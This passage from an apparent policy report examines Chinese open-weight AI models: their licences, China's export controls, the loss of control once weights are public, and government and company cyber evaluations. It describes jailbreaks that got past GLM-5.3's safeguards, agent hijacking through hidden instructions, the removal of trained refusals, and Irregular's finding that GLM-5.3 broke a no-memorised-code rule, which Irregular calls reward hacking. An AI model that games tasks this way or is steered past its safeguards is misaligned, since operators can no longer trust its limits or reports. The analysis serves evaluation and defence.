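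Moonshot has signed at least two commercial agreements, with the Chinese firm Chinasoft International and the American cloud company DigitalOcean. DigitalOcean's chief executive said his company was paying Moonshot for technical help and early access to new models. In August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30 percent of their revenue from Kimi K3.

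Moonshot asked for 30 percent of another company's sales, but the talks were at an early stage. That share would be worth a lot to a lab that is short of chips, because Moonshot would need none of its own to earn it. It would get 30 cents from each dollar of the other company's sales, whereas Z.ai keeps about 25 cents, after direct costs, from each dollar of API access it sells.

The licences have little effect on smaller hosts. SiliconFlow, the largest independent host in China, earned about $7.7 million in revenue in 2025, far below the thresholds. A large host can avoid Moonshot's terms by offering a DeepSeek or Z.ai model under the MIT licence, so Moonshot's bargaining power depends on having a clearly better model. MiniMax relaxed its terms after two months, which suggests a strict licence can drive developers away.

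### Beijing's limits on overseas access

In mid-2026, China's commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, says the talks covered closed and open models, including unreleased ones. Officials had not settled the scope, and two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

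According to the same report, Chinese legal experts discussed a tiered proposal in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China.

On October 16, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it wasn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministries took public comments until November 15.

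An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV later said that under the rules, most AI technology would remain free to export, but companies would have to register before exporting anything on the list. The rules would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", China's legal term for the data most important to national security and the economy. They would restrict the export of models of any size trained on the less sensitive "important data", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could release open models and license them abroad.

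The draft's restrictions would apply when a company transfers a model's weights or installs the model on foreign servers. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use a controlled model through an API, website or app. If Beijing enforced the restrictions strictly, foreign customers could no longer download the best Chinese models. That would remove the main attraction for companies that don't trust Chinese servers, though it would also protect the labs from foreign companies that host their models.

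### Whether support continues or Beijing rations access

The case for continued support is that China gains influence when other countries build on its models. According to the foreword by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee, researchers at a Chinese state academy describe a strategy of cheap technology exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". On this view, losses at the labs are acceptable because they bring in foreign users who will find it hard to leave.

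Beijing is more likely to ration access to the best models if it comes to see them mainly as security assets. Two sources told Reuters that Chinese officials were deeply worried that the US might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests. That fear would give Beijing a reason to keep a comparable Chinese model within China. Scarce chips and impatient shareholders could also lead the labs to hold back their best models, even without a government order.

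| | If support continues | If access becomes rationed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship weights | Public within weeks of launch | Private, or available only in China |
| Export registration | Quick and routine | Slow, or refused for the strongest models |
| Prices of the best models | Too low to cover research | Closer to American prices |
| When private money runs short | State investors step in | Labs cut research or sell only closed access |

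The evidence so far is mixed. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, while the draft export rules were still open for comment. According to Franzen, the model had outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, so it was hardly outdated. The early approval of DeepSeek and MiniMax also suggests that Beijing wants to supervise exports more than stop them. The price increases and Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed fit the rationing case, but could equally be ordinary business decisions.

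Strict limits would also hurt some of the companies Beijing is trying to promote. MiniMax earned 61 percent of its first-half revenue outside mainland China. It could keep selling online access under the draft rules, but it would lose much of the publicity that free downloads bring.

The chairmen warn that models that are cheap to adopt could become "costly to depend on". They compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later had to pay to replace. The risk is real for a company that has built many products on one model, because replacing it can take months of work. But a customer that dislikes a price increase can move to another host or run the weights itself, which wasn't possible with Huawei's equipment. MiniMax had to reverse its increase within about a week.

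The most likely outcome is between the two cases. Small models will probably stay free and cheap, because they cost little to make and attract developers. The strongest models will more often be released late, carry licence terms for large hosting companies, or stay closed. Their prices will probably rise further while chips are scarce, though competition from American labs limits the increase.

### Models already released

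None of this affects weights already downloaded. If DeepSeek closed, other hosts could keep selling access to V4-Pro, and the MIT licence has no expiry date. A Chinese export ban couldn't remove copies from servers in other countries either.

Customers of closed models have less protection. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable and Mythos. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but businesses that depended on the model had no copy to use in the meantime.

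A downloaded model becomes outdated. If open releases stopped for a year and closed models kept improving at the pace Mozilla estimates, open models would go from 4.4 months behind to 16.4. The best closed model could then handle tasks about eight times as long as the best open model could, up from 1.7 times now. Outside developers could narrow that gap by training the old weights further, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2's base into GLM-5.3, but they would have to pay for the work themselves.

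## What control remains once the weights are public

A lab that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all control over how people use the model. It can't see who runs the copies, and it can't correct or recall them. The safeguards trained into the model remain, but most are easy to undo. The most promising exception is keeping dangerous material out of the training data. This has worked for biology in small models, but it looks much less suitable for hacking, where the months before an ability reaches an open model probably protect people more than anything a lab can build into the weights.

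### The layers around a closed model

Developers protect closed models in several layers, and most of these depend on controlling the server.

| Layer | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Screening users | The operator can check customers before giving them access | Anyone can download the model |
| Filtering | Separate software blocks harmful requests and answers | Users can switch the filter off |
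| Monitoring | Logs reveal patterns of misuse | The lab can't see what happens on other people's machines |
| Banning | The operator closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Correcting | A new version replaces the old one for everyone | A new version reaches only those who install it |
| Withdrawing | The operator switches the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests | They remain until someone removes them |
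| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the material | It stays missing unless someone supplies it |

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models that are best at attacking software. A lab can't impose that condition on a model whose weights anyone can download.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show why being able to correct a model after release matters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

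Copies also multiply quickly. The download page for GLM-5.3 has shown 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. Many downloads are probably repeats, but even a few hundred independent copies would be too many to recall.

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Most users don't need the skill to do it themselves, because they can download an altered version. Companies that adapt a model for ordinary work can also weaken its refusals by accident.

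Safeguards on closed models also fail. In May 2026, Anthropic conceded in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like its Claude Mythos Preview. But an operator that discovers misuse can close the account and improve the filter, while the publisher of an open-weight model may never learn of the misuse.

After release, the main remaining points of control are download sites and hosting companies, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. Hosts can screen their customers and download sites can add checks, but neither measure affects someone who already has the files and the hardware to run them. The largest models need expensive servers and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues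 expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier.

### The preparation window

The capability lag gives defenders some time. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer can let trusted organisations use the model to find and fix their weaknesses before an open-weight model has the same ability. UK AISI calls this interval "preparation time". It starts when defenders get access to the closed model and ends when an equally capable model appears without the same safeguards.

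Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it to about 50 partners instead of the public. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. If the two models are equivalent, the partners had 143 days to prepare. Everyone else had less time, because they had to wait for the partners' findings or use weaker models.

Whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview depends on the skill. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent, according to R&D World, and Z.ai reports 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3. Both scored lower on ExploitGym, which tests the harder skill of turning a flaw into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, or 17 percent, with two hours per task. Z.ai reports 105 of 869, or 12 percent, for GLM-5.3, but the comparison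 is rough because Z.ai ran its own test and adjusted the time limit for the model's speed.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Those models came out before Mythos Preview, so by this measure GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview when Z.ai released the weights. Anthropic's own researchers had expected catching up to take longer than the 143 days between the two releases. On May 22, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, and GLM-5.3's weights came out 14 weeks later.

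### What defenders can do in five months

A company that controls its own code can fix many flaws in that time. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of an Anthropic security product used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Organisations can also take steps that don't depend on knowing about specific flaws, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, tightening network settings and keeping better logs.

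Fixing shared open-source software takes longer, because volunteers maintain much of it. By late May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects, and the model had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were both real and serious. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

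Researchers who find a flaw usually give the maintainers 90 days before publishing it, so any flaw that Anthropic reported after May 30 was still within that period when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic's public dashboard tracks the backlog. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

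| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

Nine weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, almost 4,500 reported flaws still had no known patch. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers don't announce, and the total includes minor flaws and some reports that no person had checked. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) questioned the low patching rate in May and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. The dashboard now publishes details of flaws once their disclosure period ends, which should make the figures easier to check.

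A patch protects only the people who install it. A five-month window is long enough for a well-staffed company to fix its most important software, but too short to find, check and patch flaws across the internet and get the updates installed.

The idea of a window also suits software better than biology. Nobody can patch a population against a new pathogen the way Mozilla patched Firefox. The nearest equivalents, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, depend on suppliers and governments.

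### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If an attacker can get the same help from a search engine or an older open-weight model, publishing another model adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

The American lab Thinking Machines applied this test to its open-weight Inkling models. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it concluded that releasing them was unlikely to add material risk, because people could already download models at least as capable in the dangerous fields.

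Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, with lighter checks for models well below that level. But attackers can't use a closed model as freely as an open one, so an open-weight model that trails the closed frontier by six months may still be the best tool they can get. The best existing open-weight model is therefore usually the fairer comparison.

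That comparison can miss cumulative risk, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each add 5 percent to the risk, each looks harmless beside its predecessor, but together they raise the risk by 63 percent. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend as well as each release.

Part of the case for open release is that it helps defenders against cyberattacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A defender with its own copy doesn't need a supplier's permission. Hospitals, banks and others with sensitive records can use an open model while keeping those records on their own machines. Researchers can also study the weights directly, and Thinking Machines says this is the only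 reason they learned how shallow trained refusals are. Open release also stops a few companies and countries from deciding alone who may use the technology and for what.

The case against releasing weights is that a lab can neither reverse the decision nor count the resulting harm, so even the evidence about past releases is poor. If a lab underestimates the danger of a closed model, it can restrict access the next day. Casper and colleagues cite one clear case of harm, in which altered versions of open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

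Most of the benefits don't require the most dangerous models. A slightly older model can also keep records private, support research and serve speakers of a neglected language. The argument for caution is therefore strongest for the few models that would give attackers new capabilities. Defence is a harder case because defenders do need strong models. Closed labs can offer them special access, as Anthropic does for verified security professionals, but the Hugging Face case shows that such access doesn't always work when a defender needs it.

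### Filtering the training data

Removing a model's refusals can't reveal something the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering the training text could prevent a model from learning biology relevant to weapons, even if someone later tried to teach the model that material. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

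O'Brien and colleagues' filter first searched every document for a list of technical terms. About 92 percent of documents passed, and a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, judged the rest. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had caught. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost roughly $5,800 at $2 per chip hour. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the language model.

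The researchers tested the models with public exam questions on related but harmless biology. Many of the questions were too easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning.

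O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

But the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who could do that could train the model further. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the harmless research set and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it, and the filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped with this, but all the defences failed when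 the testers combined further training with supplied text.

The experiment was also small. GLM-5.3 has over 100 times as many parameters, and DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 60 times as much text. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts by reasoning, a possibility that Thinking Machines also raises.

Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well on narrow topics or general behaviour such as abusive language. OpenAI researchers found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. The reason is hard to determine because labs rarely disclose how much text they removed.

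Filtering training data looks least promising for preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering GLM-5.3's pre-training text might have lowered its initial hacking ability, but its later gains came from practice in post-training. To make a model worse at hacking, a lab would also have to leave out that practice, and the model would probably lose some defensive skill as a result.

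### Training that resists tampering

Another approach is to train a finished model so that later changes can't easily restore a dangerous ability. This would suit labs that have already paid for a base model and don't want to train a new one on filtered text. The results so far have been disappointing. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make that training expensive.

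It is also hard to tell which methods work best, because researchers have tested them against different attacks and measured success in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to fix this with a common test that puts 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering. Most earlier methods try to preserve a model's refusals. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has the more ambitious goal of stopping a released model from learning a chosen skill from new data, without making it worse at ordinary work.

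Other researchers have tried to confine a dangerous ability to one part of the model, so that the lab could leave that part out of the download. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at small scale. They also mention encrypted models that run only with the developer's authorisation, but nobody has demonstrated one at the size of a frontier model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for options between fully closed and fully open release, calls built-in safeguards early-stage.

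### Testing altered versions and releasing in stages

Since refusals won't last, a lab needs to know what its model can do without them. Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related science and hacking. These versions did no better than existing open-weight models. The lab also gave four outside organisations early access to look for dangerous abilities and other faults.

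This kind of test is practical today, and UK AISI ranks audits with full access to the model among the two most important measures, along with filtering the training data. But it can only inform the decision to publish. A test shows the minimum an altered model can do, because someone with better data or more time may get more out of it later. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between what a model can do with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger, so testing only the version with safeguards becomes more misleading.

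In a staged release, a lab publishes the weights last, if at all, because that step is irreversible. It can first give selected defenders access through its own servers, then open a monitored service to the public. It can also let customers fine-tune the model on those servers, which gives them much of the flexibility of open weights while the lab can still watch for misuse and revoke access.

Nobody has measured how much harm staging prevents. The benefit probably depends on how long the stages last and what defenders do in the meantime. Z.ai's two extra weeks for GLM-5.3 were about the average time maintainers need to patch one serious flaw. A delay of several months would help defenders more, but would also give the lab more time to sell the model without competition from other hosts. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

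## Evidence on cyber and biological misuse

Open-weight models became much better at attacking software during 2026. Tests by two governments and several companies found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, is well ahead of earlier open-weight models and can turn some known flaws into working attacks. It is much less clear how much harm open-weight models have caused, and defenders use them too. GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions more often than American models do, but there is little evidence on whether its answers would help anyone make a weapon.

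### How ExploitBench scores an attack

Many of the results below come from ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CAISI, it uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software in Google's Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark software then runs the attack and checks which of 16 capabilities it achieved.

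The easier capabilities include reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. The hardest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. A model's score is the share of capabilities it achieves, so one that averages 4 of the 16 per flaw scores 25 percent.

Attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw against people who haven't installed the patch yet. ExploitBench tests that situation fairly directly, but it doesn't test whether a model can find a flaw that nobody knows about. It also runs V8 by itself. In a real browser, an attacker who got through V8 would still have to get past the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer.

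### GLM-5.2 and the wording of a request

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 tested what the model could do and what it would agree to do. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 38 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview. It also solved 39 percent of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 48 percent for Opus 4.8 and 71 percent for GPT-5.5. The American models were tested with their external filters switched off.

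To test whether GLM-5.2 would comply with openly malicious requests, CAISI wrote 30 of them, on topics such as sabotage and evading security software. The model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which reword a request to get around a refusal, and used whichever worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

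But GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, each of which allowed up to 300 messages. These tasks involve building a real attack, which is more dangerous than answering one question, but they don't mention a crime. Security staff build the same attacks to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that refused all such work would be of little use to them. An attacker can make the same requests without stating their purpose.

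Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have about a 6 percent chance of refusing none of ten. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also complied in later tests, so GLM-5.2's result was probably not due to chance.

CAISI calls these results a lower bound on the ease of misuse, because it left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place.

GLM-5.2 did better on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads while working for someone else. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. It then used software to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American ones. Resistance to hijacking protects a company that uses the model as an office assistant, but it doesn't hinder someone who wants to misuse the model,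 because that person gives the instructions directly.

### Kimi K3's partial successes

In the joint assessment by UK AISI and US CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It achieved an average of about five of the 16 capabilities for each flaw. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

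They also ran Kimi K3 ten times on the 32-step network attack that UK AISI used to measure the capability lag.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

After one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success. In a network with working defences, though, the failed attempts could alert someone.

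UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The assessment was preliminary, and its estimate of overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark, ExploitBench.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues from Kimi K3's results that the alarm about open-weight models may be greater than the threat. Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models by a wide margin, which supports that view, but GLM-5.3 fits it less well.

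### GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench

Z.ai's download page for GLM-5.3 says that the model's cyber capability developed "faster than we expected" during post-training.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that CAISI's assessment, published on September 17, 2026, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its own assessment on October 30. Four weeks earlier, after testing GLM-5.2, it had reported that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It repeated the test with GLM-5.3 because that conclusion might already be out of date.

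The table compares ExploitBench scores, in percent, from different testers. The Japanese results and CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. Z.ai's figure for Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, comes from Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

| Model | Z.ai | CAISI | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24 | 21 | 21 |
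| Opus 4.8 | – | 38 | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 | 61 | 52 |
| Mythos Preview | – | 57 | – |
| Mythos 5 | 78 | – | – |

All three found that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score. The two government bodies also placed it well above Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells to the public. CAISI's 61 percent is probably a little high, because it ran each task three times and kept the best result, while the Japanese institute generally ran each task once. For the same reason, the CAISI column doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview.

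GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level on eight of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test. It achieved arbitrary code execution on seven, and on the eighth it could control which instruction the program ran next. Opus 4.8 reached that level once and GLM-5.2 never did. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading American models, which had averaged 20 cases of arbitrary code execution in the joint assessment of Kimi K3.

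The attacks were cheap. All 41 tasks would have cost about $679 at commercial prices, or $17 each, and took an average of 1.8 hours each. The total works out to about $85 for each attack at the top level. GLM-5.3 used more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the easiest level for the first time, but the tokens cost about half as much, $3.70 against $7.26.

These tests are not fully independent, because they all use the same 41 flaws in one piece of software. If ExploitBench happened to suit GLM-5.3, every tester would overrate the model, so results from other tests are useful.

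### Tests by Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic published its study of GLM-5.3 on September 29. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts at building an attack (12 percent), and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 (14 percent). The difference could be due to chance.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open-weight models as dangerous. Government results support Anthropic's claims about GLM-5.3's ability to build attacks. CAISI and the Japanese institute both measured a large improvement over GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's own scores also show one. Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 is about level with Mythos Preview has less outside support, because Barry places GLM-5.3 with closed models released before Mythos Preview.

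GLM-5.3 is clearly behind the newest closed models. In a test that Z.ai ran, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra time helped Mythos 5 more, so a short test could understate its lead on long jobs. The comparison is fairly credible because Z.ai has little reason to exaggerate a competitor's lead.

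The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole cyberattacks, using 13 scenarios that draw on real incidents. Each requires a model to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once and refused none, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). In those three, it moved from one compromised application to internal services, worked across several machines, and repaired its own scripts when they broke.

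That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Succeeding "at least once" is a low bar, because it shows that the model can carry out an attack but not how many attempts an attacker would need.

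### Why a score can be too high or too low

A model can look more capable than it is if it remembers the code used to test it. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs reviewed, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which it could compare with the altered version to find the flaw. In some runs, the remembered code provided an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same.

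The Japanese institute gives a similar warning about ExploitBench. All the software flaws it tests are public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen explanations of them, or complete attacks, during training. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model can exploit unknown flaws. It is more relevant to unpatched systems, where an attack can work whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

In another set of tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did it anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by breaking a rule the task depends on. This is a risk mainly for legitimate users. For example, a company might ask the model to test one server and forbid it to touch another. Irregular advises checking how well the model keeps to such limits before giving it more access.

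A poor test setup can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for GLM-5.2. On 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the scoring tool. The institute changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model. Submissions rose from 19 to 181, and the score rose to 52 percent. The institute couldn't tell which setting had made the difference.

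If the institute had published its first result, it would have wrongly reported that GLM-5.3 was a step backwards. Testers of other models might make the same mistake without noticing, especially if they expect a low score. Attackers can also freely adjust the software around an open-weight model, so the institute cautions that failing to find an ability doesn't prove that a model lacks it.

### Getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards

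Before publishing the weights, Z.ai told Reuters that it would strengthen the model's safeguards and restrict its most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Fasano and colleagues tested the released model's safeguards and got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

These rates come only from Anthropic, which chose the techniques. Anthropic has presumably trained Claude to resist attacks it knows about, so a rate of zero for Claude doesn't mean no technique would work. Public jailbreaks achieved little in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, but the two studies tested different models, used different requests and may have counted success differently, any of which could explain the contrast.

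Still, other tests support the general finding that Z.ai's safeguards offer little protection. GLM-5.2 never refused to build an attack for CAISI, and GLM-5.3 never refused one of Irregular's scenarios, so the testers didn't need to bypass any safeguards there.

The bypass rate matters most for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company, since those with the weights can remove the refusals.

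### What attackers are known to have done

There is much less evidence from real attacks than from tests. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that people on hacker forums were discussing how to misuse GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June. But an expert told Axios that most of the AI-written malware seen so far was poor. The forum posts show interest in misuse but don't show whether anyone succeeded, and the poor quality of malware in June is weak evidence of what a model released in August can write.

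The Japanese institute mentions reports of more practical misuse, in which attackers broke into a company's cloud account and ran an open-weight model there. An attacker who uses a victim's servers doesn't pay for hardware and avoids a hosting company's monitoring.

A DeepSeek model reportedly had a role in the autumn 2026 breaches of South Korean financial institutions. Finding a model among an attacker's tools doesn't show that the attack depended on it, because the attacker might have succeeded with a different model or with ordinary hacking software. To judge the model's contribution, investigators would need to know which steps the attackers used it for and whether they could have done those steps without it.

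The public record of misuse is probably incomplete. Nobody monitors private copies of GLM-5.3, so investigators learn that attackers used one only if the attackers leave evidence. A small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

### What defenders have gained

Z.ai also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws in real software and reported 2,436 in 269 projects, including operating systems, browser engines and network software, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some were about 40 years old. If even a modest share of the 2,436 are real and serious, finding them substantially benefits everyone who uses the software.

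Outsiders can't yet check most of the flaws. Noze's analysis of the launch, *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), reports that as of August 18, Z.ai had disclosed 53 and was keeping 2,383 confidential. Partner organisations had submitted most of them. Sources also disagree about their severity. Noze counts 1,097 as critical or high, while SC Media calls the same 1,097 "medium-to-high".

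A raw count can also be far larger than the number of real discoveries. Noze points out that the researchers who built CyberGym, the benchmark on which GLM-5.3 did best, got 759 crashes from their own search for previously unknown flaws. They checked the crashes by hand and confirmed nine such flaws, or one for every 84 crashes. Z.ai's total may already exclude duplicates and false alarms, so this ratio can't be applied to it directly. Anthropic's reports from Mythos Preview held up much better when reviewers checked them.

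Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights ten days after Noze's count, when maintainers were very unlikely to have fixed most of the 2,383 flaws. Anyone with the weights could then run a similar search and might find some of the same flaws. Axios reported that Z.ai had given selected security partners earlier access in controlled environments, so some defenders had a short head start.

Anthropic's selected partners used Mythos Preview, a closed model, to find more than 10,000 flaws, so defenders don't always need open weights to benefit from AI. But Anthropic says GLM-5.3's abilities can also help people who secure their own systems.

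The Japanese institute suggests another defensive use, which doesn't require running the model. Security teams usually have more flaws than they have time to fix, so they rank them by technical severity and by whether attackers are known to be exploiting them. The institute would also consider whether an open-weight model has built a working attack on the flaw in tests. If one has, a company would check whether it uses the affected version, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether the patch is installed. The institute hasn't tested whether this leads to better decisions, and it warns against postponing a patch just because a model failed to attack the flaw.

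### The balance in cybersecurity

There is good evidence that GLM-5.3 made a dangerous ability much easier to get. Attackers with some experience probably gain the most, because they can tell when the model has made a mistake and can supply what it lacks, such as initial access to a network.

It isn't yet clear whether attackers or defenders have gained more. The large backlog of unpatched flaws probably favours attackers in the first months after a model's release, above all against hospitals, small companies and others that are slow to install patches. Well-staffed organisations may gain more than attackers, because they can use the same model to check their own systems first.

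### Biology

Biological misuse is harder to test for than cyber misuse. An AI model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, and a tester can run the code to see whether it works. Biological misuse requires a person to obtain materials and do laboratory work, so testing only a model's written answers leaves out many of the ways an attacker could fail.

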